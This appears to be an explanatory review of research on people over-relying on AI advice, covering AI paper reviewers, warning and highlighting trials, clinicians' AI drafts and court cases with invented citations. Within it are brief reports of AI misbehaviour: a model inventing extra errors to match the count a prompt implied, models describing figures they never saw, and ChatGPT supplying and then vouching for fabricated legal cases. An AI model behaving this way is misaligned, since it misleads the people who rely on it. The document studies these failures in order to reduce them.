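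The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong rate, using an AI model to review short financial briefs. When Lijo told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Human reviewers may respond differently.

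### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers find the same errors hard to catch. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 errors and each reviewer misses 40% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will catch 24 of the 40 errors the first missed, leaving 16. But if those 40 are also hard for the second reviewer, who misses 80% of them, the second reviewer will catch only 8, leaving 32.

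Reviewers with the same knowledge are likely to miss the same errors. In the paracetamol example, the man's sister would probably miss what he missed, while a pharmacist would probably catch the interaction with warfarin. A second reviewer may also check less carefully because someone has already read the text.

Figures from software inspection suggest that reviewers often miss the same errors. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), individual inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors and groups find 70% to 80%. If inspectors each found half of the errors independently, two would together find 75% and four would find 94%. A group therefore seems to do about as well as two independent inspectors.

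The problem is worse when errors are rare, because rarity biases every reviewer in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes among seven people missed even more, because if each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

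That result is a stronger argument against voting than against second reviewers. If a hospital let any one reviewer stop a document, adding reviewers could only reduce missed errors, though it would also produce more false alarms. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets in earlier experiments.

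### AI reviewers

A second reviewer can also be an AI. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to help human reviewers find bugs in computer code by writing criticisms of it. Researchers have since tested AI reviewers mostly on scientific papers, where they can plant errors and count how many the AI finds.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted another part of the paper, such as a number in the abstract that disagreed with a table, so a reviewer could find it using the paper alone. Two openly available models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. They also gave good and bad papers nearly the same scores. When they received only the text, they described figures they had not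 seen in half of their reviews.

Both models were already old by then, and newer ones do much better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested models and commercial reviewing tools on them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, while the worst, a commercial tool, found 30. These scores depend heavily on which errors Litvak chose, since the models found nearly all of an easier first set.

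All the systems together found 93 errors and missed seven. Litvak presents this as a strong case for combining them, and it is a real gain over 71. But if the 11 systems in the published ranking had missed errors independently, together they would have missed about 0.015 of an error, or effectively none. All seven missed errors were omissions that left no clue in the text, and using more systems did not help find them. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

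*Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared asking a model to review text in the conversation that had produced it with asking the same model in a new conversation, which might give an independent opinion. Neither approach was consistently better, and their detection rates differed by no more than 6 percentage points for any type of error.

Real mistakes are also harder to find than planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a reviewing system on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well out of date. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions they had planted in papers' main claims, with an error counting as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. It also reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, and identified that mistake in 16% of cases, or 26% if a similar criticism counted. Part of the drop may be due to the difference in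 subject, because the system was designed for machine learning and the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics.

Most of these tests don't count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. An AI reviewer may also supply as many errors as its user seems to expect. In one case described in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage, then exactly six when the instructions suggested there were six. The five additions were trivial or not errors. A patient who asks one chatbot to check another will therefore still have to judge which objections are right.

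## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Most of the remedies researchers have tested are meant to change how people use the AI's answers, not the answers themselves. They range from a one-line warning to a 30-second delay before the answer appears. Any of them may work just by making people warier of all advice, so their drawbacks include the good advice that people reject, as well as the extra time and annoyance.

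### General warnings

The simplest remedy is a warning such as the one ChatGPT has displayed to its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, read an explanation under ChatGPT's name arguing for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly chose which students also saw the warning, prominently displayed.

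Students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and in 15.9% with it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the students averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice.

The word "fail" in the title is stronger than the data support. Given the 95% range for the effect, the warning could have cut switching to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was never clearly wrong, and the trial can't show whether the warning helps people tell good advice from bad. Among students who kept their own diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others.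 This hints that the warning made students think, though the gap could be due to chance.

Perhaps people need reasons to doubt an answer, which a one-line warning doesn't give them. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested a fuller warning on members of the public. In their first experiment, with 603 American adults, most participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements about it. Some had first read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false, which the researchers call an inoculation. Others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article.

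The inoculation lowered people's trust in AI text in general, but the article still influenced their views about as much as it did those of people who had no warning. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence. For each warning, the data were nearly six times as likely if it made no difference to the article's influence as if it did. Someone can believe that AI often makes things up and still see nothing wrong with a particular article. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their participants didn't know enough economics to find the flaws.

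A second experiment, with 620 people, added a debunking, a 77-word note after the article. According to the note, fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and critics of the theory had several objections. The debunking reduced the article's influence. People who read both a longer inoculation and the debunking held views that were not measurably different from those of people who had not seen the arguments. The effect of the inoculation alone was again not statistically significant, but it was about two-thirds the size of the debunking's, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

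Debunking can help with errors that are already known and spreading. It is little use against a new mistake in a private conversation, because someone has to know about the mistake before writing a debunking note, and a developer who knew could correct the answer instead. Spearing and colleagues also didn't give any inoculated group a sound article, so we don't know how much accurate information people would dismiss after being inoculated.

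### Describing where the AI fails

A warning on every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested notes describing the kinds of cases an AI gets wrong in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another had suggestions from a simulated AI, and a third had both the suggestions and the notes.

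Each person judged 30 items. The researchers described the AI as 90% accurate, and it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two categories in which it was only 40% and 20% accurate. For these ten items, the third group of participants saw a note describing the weakness, for example that the model confuses two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

People who had only the AI's suggestions did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, and adding the woodpecker note removed that harm. However, the note nearly gave people the answer, because if the AI usually mistakes one woodpecker for the other, the bird is probably the one it didn't name. The notes made no significant difference for the other five groups of difficult items, so Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the notes as improving people's checking of errors in all three domains.

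Even very informative notes can be hard to use, as the task of spotting fake reviews shows. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time could have given the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer on all ten reviews with notes would have produced seven right answers, compared with three from following it. But people with the notes did not do significantly better on these reviews than people without them. They may have responded to a low accuracy figure by using their own judgement, but people working alone were right only 56% of the time on this task. Over the whole task, the accuracy of people with the notes rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each review, so some of them may have been learning to use the notes.

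Overall, people with AI and notes did better than people with no AI on two of the three tasks, but not significantly better than people with AI alone. Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The notes had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

To be as useful as the woodpecker note, a medical warning would have to name the likely alternative. For example, "This system often mistakes condition A for condition B" gives a doctor something specific to check. A general warning that the system is unreliable on rare diseases would mostly just worry patients, and only those who know their disease is rare. Developers would also have to find out where the system tends to fail, which is much easier for a system that sorts birds than for a chatbot that people can ask about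 anything.

### Highlighting doubtful parts of an answer

Software can also mark individual words or numbers that are likely to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) first measured over-reliance in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* by having 90 people choose between pairs of cars. People using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using an ordinary search engine and enjoyed the work more. But on a pair for which the tool tended to give a wrong measurement, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

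In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool to make three such comparisons. The tool's first answer for the third comparison often contained an error. Some participants saw a red highlight on any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. Another group saw the same red highlights, plus green ones on the remaining measurements.

| Highlighting | Right choice on the third comparison |
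|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Highlighting worked because it led people to ask the tool follow-up questions, mostly when its answer was wrong. Among those who saw highlights and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was wrong. Of 19 comparable people without highlights, only two asked a follow-up question on either pair.

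People with highlights took somewhat longer. On average, they also rated the tool's reliability and the experience of using it slightly lower, by up to half a point out of five, but none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. Accuracy on the first two comparisons was about the same with and without highlights.

These conditions strongly favoured highlighting. The researchers chose an error where the model's confidence was low, so the red highlight appeared in the right place. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every query about that pair after the first, so anyone who asked again could get the right answer. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, as one did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues when people questioned it about its false ranking.

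Results on medical questions are less encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared plain answers with three displays of the model's uncertainty, ranging from marks on single words to a rating of the whole answer. People answered 65.7% of questions correctly with plain answers and 61.7% to 64.8% with the displays. None of the differences was significant, and people took about as long in every group. The paper suggests that the model's estimates may have been overconfident and that some participants found the questions too hard. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got half of them wrong. Marking uncertain claims may help less with a diagnosis than with a car's cargo space, which is easy to check.

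### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing can be used without knowing where the errors are. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

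In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once, sometimes with a statement of how confident the AI was. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which a message on the screen announced that the AI was processing the image.

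The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results below combine them.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people in the forcing designs still did much worse than those who never saw a suggestion. Forcing did not improve results across all the meals, which implies that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so the published averages imply that people followed about 72% of its correct suggestions in the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing.

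On these figures, sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and response bias moved from about −0.5 to −0.2. People became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and less inclined to accept either. The 5-point drop in acceptance of good advice could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises total accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, forcing would, at the same rates, prevent about four mistakes in every 1,000 answers and cause about 49. That could still be worthwhile for drug doses if the four prevented mistakes were dangerous and the 49 added ones only inconvenient.

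Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing gave more help to people with a greater need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking), but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in this group and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more on a stricter score, which also required finding the best replacement. That score rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, where the rise could be chance.

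Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) or less trusting of the AI (3.72 against 3.91). People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses the design its users rate highest could easily discard one that protects them.

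### A disclaimer, highlighting and hidden answers compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in one experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then read advice from GPT-4o, which was bad about as often as it was good, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. For the others, the researchers changed it in one of these ways:

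- Disclaimer: the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Highlighting: red and pink marked the words about which the model was less certain.
- Implicit answer: the advice gave the argument or the steps of a calculation but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% afterwards. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always ended up with the right answer when either they or the AI had it. No remedy significantly changed final accuracy. With highlighting and implicit answers, people followed less of the wrong advice but also seemed to follow less of the right advice. In the jar task, no remedy improved appropriate reliance. Implicit answers took people significantly longer to use, and highlighting lowered their opinion of the advice.

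The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people accepted good advice by the rate at which they accepted bad advice. This ratio tends to be higher for more cautious people, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepts 69% of good advice and 50% of bad has a ratio of about 1.4, while a warier person who accepts 50% of good advice and 31% of bad has a ratio of about 1.6, although both have a sensitivity of 0.5. Most of the remedies failed to raise the ratio significantly, even though making people more cautious would tend to raise it.

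The exception was the disclaimer on the reasoning questions. People who saw it resisted more wrong advice and also accepted more right advice, so it seems to have helped them tell the two apart. This is surprising given the results from medical students and readers of the economics article. It may be because the disclaimer asks people to check the advice against their own problem, and a reasoning question contains everything they need to do that. Medical students couldn't settle the ambiguous diagnoses by rereading, and people who knew little economics couldn't see the flaws in the article.

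The result could also be luck. Testing three remedies on two kinds of task makes six comparisons, and even if none of the remedies worked, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would look significant. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect, because people learn to ignore warnings they see every day.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, as in the "update" design of Buçinca and colleagues. This may have already reduced over-reliance, leaving less for the other remedies to remove. Participants still made many mistakes, and in some conditions their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

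### A traffic light for physicians

The most relevant trial for medicine is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as well as a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

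The percentage was the average confidence of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the registered plan, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. Reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for something that takes a moment to read, although a gain at the lower end of the range would hardly matter in practice. By comparison, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, which used an older model.

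The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't show which ones improved. If the signals helped only on the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The rise must have been larger if the signals also made physicians reject sound recommendations.

The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the physicians saw both or neither. The light might have produced the whole gain. The figure could even have done harm, because a high figure might reassure people, and ChatGPT's record on standard tests is a poor guide to a set of recommendations in which half contain planted errors. The same overall gain of 7.6 points could come from 3.8 points for each, or from a gain of 10 from the light and a loss of 2.4 from the figure. Researchers would need two more groups to separate the effects, one that sees only the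 figure and one that sees only the light. The answer matters to hospitals because they could display the figure for free, while the light requires three models to assess every recommendation.

### When the other models share the error

The planted errors probably made the light look more dependable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers had altered the recommendations, so a model that could reach the right diagnosis could detect the errors. This applied to GPT-5.1 too, because the errors were not its own. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis as correct.

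Suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 80% and it is 95% confident in a wrong recommendation. If the other two models give that recommendation 90% and 30%, the average is 72% and the light is red. If they share the error and give it 90% and 95%, the average is 93% and the light is orange. Many correct recommendations would also be orange, because the light turns green only when all three models are completely certain. When the models share the error, the physician would therefore see an ordinary colour and a reassuring number beside a wrong diagnosis, and might be better off without the light.

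The AI reviewers that Litvak tested missed some of the same omissions, so shared errors are a realistic worry. A rater from another company is more independent than the adviser itself, but it may have been trained on many of the same texts. Here it also receives the same written case, so any symptom the physician left out is missing for all three models.

A different problem arises when wrong recommendations are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights are justified. If 2% are wrong, only about 16% of red lights are justified. Physicians who find that about five out of six red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, so the gain could shrink even if the light worked as well as before.

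### Training in the use of AI

All 72 physicians had already completed at least ten hours of training with a language model, including practice in evaluating its output, and the signals still improved their scores. Training therefore leaves some over-reliance in place, as it did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Neither trial had an untrained group, so we can't tell from them how much training helps.

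Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI will probably have only a modest effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases did. Doctors have to remember a lesson during a busy clinic, but they don't have to remember a forcing design because it is part of the screen. The inoculation that Spearing and colleagues used was in effect a very short lesson on the weaknesses of AI, and it changed people's general attitude more clearly than their response to a particular article.

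Teaching can also make people too suspicious. *Echoes of Doubt* cites evidence that warnings about misinformation sometimes lead people to classify true information as false. A course built mainly on examples of AI errors could similarly lead students to reject correct medical advice. An examiner who tested them only on flawed answers would record the added suspicion as a success.

Practice may be more useful than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then did a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. It also notes that little research has evaluated the risks of AI use at this stage of training. Such exercises could give students the immediate feedback that helped people in the puzzle experiments. Teachers can provide it because they know the right diagnosis in advance.

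A proper trial would randomly assign physicians to take a course or to wait for it, then give everyone a mix of sound and flawed AI recommendations. If the course works, trained physicians should reject more of the flawed ones than the waiting group does, and accept about as many of the sound ones. The researchers would repeat the test some months later, since a course whose effect had worn off by then would need regular repetition. Patients face a more basic difficulty, because a course on how chatbots fail doesn't teach them medicine.

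### Matching the remedy to the user

People who can check an answer themselves mainly need a reason to do it. A dermatologist with a question in their own specialty, or a programmer who can run the code, usually knows enough to find a mistake but may accept the AI's answer without checking. Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's suits them well because they can then compare the two, and it adds little work when they would have formed an opinion anyway. On routine questions, a button that shows the AI's answer on request would be less irritating than a fixed wait.

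Other people can check an answer only with extra effort or delay, such as a nurse who has to phone a pharmacist or a patient who can get an appointment next week. They can't check everything, and making them think harder about every answer wastes effort. Highlighting, case-specific lights and notes about known failures suit them best because these help them choose which answers to check. Even a rough signal, like the nurse's doubts in the earlier example, can make those checks worthwhile. But if the signal misses the AI's most confident errors, people will check other answers instead.

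These remedies do little for someone who cannot check the advice at all. Answering first is little help to the patient who reads that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, because the patient's own guess may well be the same. A disclaimer that recommends checking doesn't help a patient who has nowhere to check. A highlight can make the patient distrust the advice, but it doesn't provide the right diet, and arguments for and against would leave a non-specialist to judge between them. Protection has to come from the people who build the system or offer the service. They can make the model more accurate, have it express doubt where it is likely to be wrong, and put the patient in touch with someone who knows the subject. A line about asking the hospital's dietitian before cutting down on fat would probably do more good than any general warning about AI.

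## Conversation records and court cases

Experimenters know which answers are wrong, because they chose or checked them, and they can compare people who saw an answer with people who didn't. But their participants seldom have much to lose. Records of real use come from people who had a patient waiting, a claim for damages or a professional reputation at stake, and nobody had told them to look for mistakes. These records show what people do when left to themselves, and occasionally how a mistake affected them, but rarely how often the AI was wrong or what the same people would have done without it.

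### What people reply to a chatbot

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people type after a chatbot answers them. They took 489,283 pairs, each an answer and the user's next message, from two collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share.

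A language model then sorted the replies. About three-quarters of them (368,644) responded to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and it put these into three groups:

- Checking: the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "Are you sure?"
- Challenging: the user says that the answer is wrong or proposes a different one.
- Accepting: the user carries on without doing either.

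Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies and accepted it in the other 71.3%.

The 71.3% acceptance rate doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody established whether the answers were right, and people should accept right answers. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, users could have accepted all 50 or none of them, and the overall rate could still be 71.3%. The records also leave out clicks on links and searches elsewhere. A patient who read that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, looked it up on a hospital's website and came back to ask about something else would count as accepting the advice.

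Checking and challenging are just as hard to interpret. Someone who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have made the mistake, and someone who challenges an answer may be objecting to one that was correct.

The figures also leave out the last answer in every conversation, because every pair needs a reply. That answer may well be the one the person acts on. A patient who asks one question, reads the warning about fat and closes the page is not counted at all. There may be many such people. The ShareChat release that Biswas and Lin inspected held 129,584 conversations, but only 44,847 supplied a pair, presumably because most of the others stopped after one answer.

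The sorting was also imperfect. One person who reviewed a sample of the labels disagreed with 19% of those marked "accepting". If all of these were really checks or challenges, about 42% of replies would have questioned the answer, instead of 28.7%.

### Answers that mention a source without giving one

Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for phrases that appeal to an outside authority, such as "research suggests". They found such phrases in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%.

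Both figures are rough. In a check of about 20 answers that the software had flagged, only 67% invoked an authority, which would lower the 31.9% figure to about 21%. The figure for web addresses probably understates what users saw, because the saved conversations may omit links that appeared on the screen. Perplexity is a search tool known for showing its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in these records contain a written web address.

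Whether an answer invoked an authority was almost unrelated to whether it gave a web address (a correlation of 0.03). Readers who trust an answer because it mentions research are therefore relying on a poor indicator of whether it gives a source they can open and check.

Users questioned answers more often when a web address was present. After adjusting for platform, topic and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high with an address, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. This doesn't show that the addresses made users more careful. Some users may have asked for one because they already had doubts, and chatbots may give them more often on disputed subjects.

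Expressions of doubt made surprisingly little difference, raising the ratio of checking to accepting by 10% and the ratio of challenging to accepting by 4%. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the wording of a short answer had a very large effect on reliance. The two results are compatible because the software counted a hedge anywhere in a long answer, even a routine "may be", and users put off by a hedge could have looked elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

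People questioned answers more in some subjects than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, Biswas and Lin identified the tenth in which users questioned the largest share of answers (more than 70%). This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users notice a mistake without any effort when a program won't run. The study has no separate categories for medicine or law, so we can't tell how often people question a chatbot's answers about either.

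There is also little sign that doubting one answer makes people much warier of the next. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the following one, but mostly because some conversations had frequent questioning throughout. When answers were compared within the same conversation, the estimated effect ranged from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 7.6, depending on the method.

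### Drafts that clinicians ignore or rewrite

In hospitals, researchers can compare what the AI wrote with what the clinician sent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found seven studies of AI-drafted replies to patients in working hospital systems. All seven used GPT-4, which is now well out of date. In the three that reported how often clinicians started from the draft instead of a blank page, the rates were 12%, 17.5% (later 35.8%) and 20%. A later analysis of 75 health professionals in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), found a rate of 19.4%.

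In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, and clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, the initial rate, then they made few or no edits to about one in seven of the drafts they used.

Use was higher in a Dutch hospital where Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues followed 100 clinicians for 16 weeks (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 2025). The clinicians started from the AI draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), although the software did not let them send a draft directly. By one measure of shared wording, 302 of those 529 replies matched the draft by less than 10%. By another, the same 302 replies typically had an overlap of 58%, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page, so the clinicians probably kept more of the drafts than the first measure suggests.

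Some of the changes were medical. In one draft from the Dutch hospital, the advice to a patient recovering from norovirus was to wait up to three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician, who knew the sample was for a bowel inflammation test, changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

### Why editing does not prove that a draft was wrong

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work an AI draft would save clinicians. Clinicians wrote the replies in the study's dataset of 146,000 conversations. Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, could suggest otherwise because it describes a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies. The hospital network does not allow the researchers' models to answer live messages. The researchers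 used most of the conversations to train models, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

Their main score combines the share of the draft that the clinician could keep with the share of the final reply that the draft already covers:

Score = 2 × (share kept × share covered) ÷ (share kept + share covered)

If a draft has eight sentences, the clinician's own reply has four, and two sentences match, the clinician could keep 25% of the draft. Those two sentences cover 50% of the reply, so the score is 33%. Seegmiller and colleagues treat this score as the expected saving in edits. The best AI systems scored 25% to 26%.

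When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the score was also low, at 24%. Two competent clinicians can evidently answer the same message in very different words or make different points, so a heavily edited draft may have contained no mistakes.

A draft can also need rewriting because of what it leaves out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2%. Some of the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies using a list of themes that included such questions, so busy clinicians may ask fewer. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might call for changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

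### Low use in hospitals and missed errors in simulations

These results seem hard to reconcile with the simulation by Biro and Ratwani's team, in which physicians failed to correct about 70% of the errors. The results differ partly because the hospital figures cover every draft, including those clinicians ignored, while the simulation covers drafts that physicians had to review.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians use 20% of the drafts, regardless of quality, they will start from ten of the faulty ones. They would fail to correct about seven of those at the rates in the simulation. If they used 60%, they would fail to correct about 21. Low use therefore protects patients even if clinicians are no better at spotting errors. Clinicians may do better than this, because they can discard a draft that looks wrong and start again.

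Frequent editing is less reassuring, because some physicians in the simulation edited a draft but left its error in. More encouragingly, physicians in another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. But the review mostly reports rates of use, time, workload and ratings of the drafts. It doesn't appear to include a count of wrong statements in the messages patients received, so we can't tell from these pilots how many errors got through.

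The protection could also disappear as the drafts improve. Physicians already accept much more of the AI text in notes that software writes after listening to a consultation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. These figures cover only the 960 notes, out of 7,545, for which the software's supplier reported edits. The physician was also present at the consultation, which makes mistakes easier to notice.

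### How invented cases reached a judge in New York

A wrong reply to a patient may never be discovered, but in court an opponent has a strong interest in finding mistakes and usually the means to look for them. This is how *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example of over-reliance, became public.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions that supported his client. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which supplied cases with names, courts and quotations. Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without looking up the cases it cited.

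In March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the decisions that Mata's lawyers, LoDuca and Schwartz, had cited. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw them. Judge P. Kevin Castel then ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. The two lawyers now filed ChatGPT's text as if it came from real judgments. They did not admit its source until Castel threatened to punish them. In June, he fined them and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

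Schwartz's original mistake was over-reliance, but the judge made clear that he would have viewed the case differently if the lawyers had owned up in March. We can therefore learn little from the fine about how courts treat an honest failure to check. The case is more useful as an example of someone who had doubts but took them to the chatbot that had made the error, much as some participants did in Liu and colleagues' study, which logged their work with a misleading chatbot.

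Lawyers were still filing unchecked AI text three years later. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The clerk's discovery should have given the lawyer a strong reason to check the rest of the draft.

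### People without a lawyer

Felicity Harber represented herself in *Harber v. HMRC*, a British tax case from 2023. She was appealing against a penalty for failing to tell the tax authority, HMRC, about tax due on a property she had sold. To show that she had a reasonable excuse, she gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had succeeded, but none of the decisions existed. She said that a friend in a solicitor's office had provided the summaries, and she accepted that they might have come from AI.

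The tribunal believed that Harber had not known the cases were false and did not know how to look them up, although genuine decisions are free online. Six of the nine summaries used the American spelling "favor", which is odd in a British judgment, but a lay person had little reason to see it as a warning. Harber asked how the tribunal could be sure that HMRC's cases were real, which was a fair question from someone who could not tell the two sets apart. She lost because the tribunal found that she had no reasonable excuse for missing the tax deadline.

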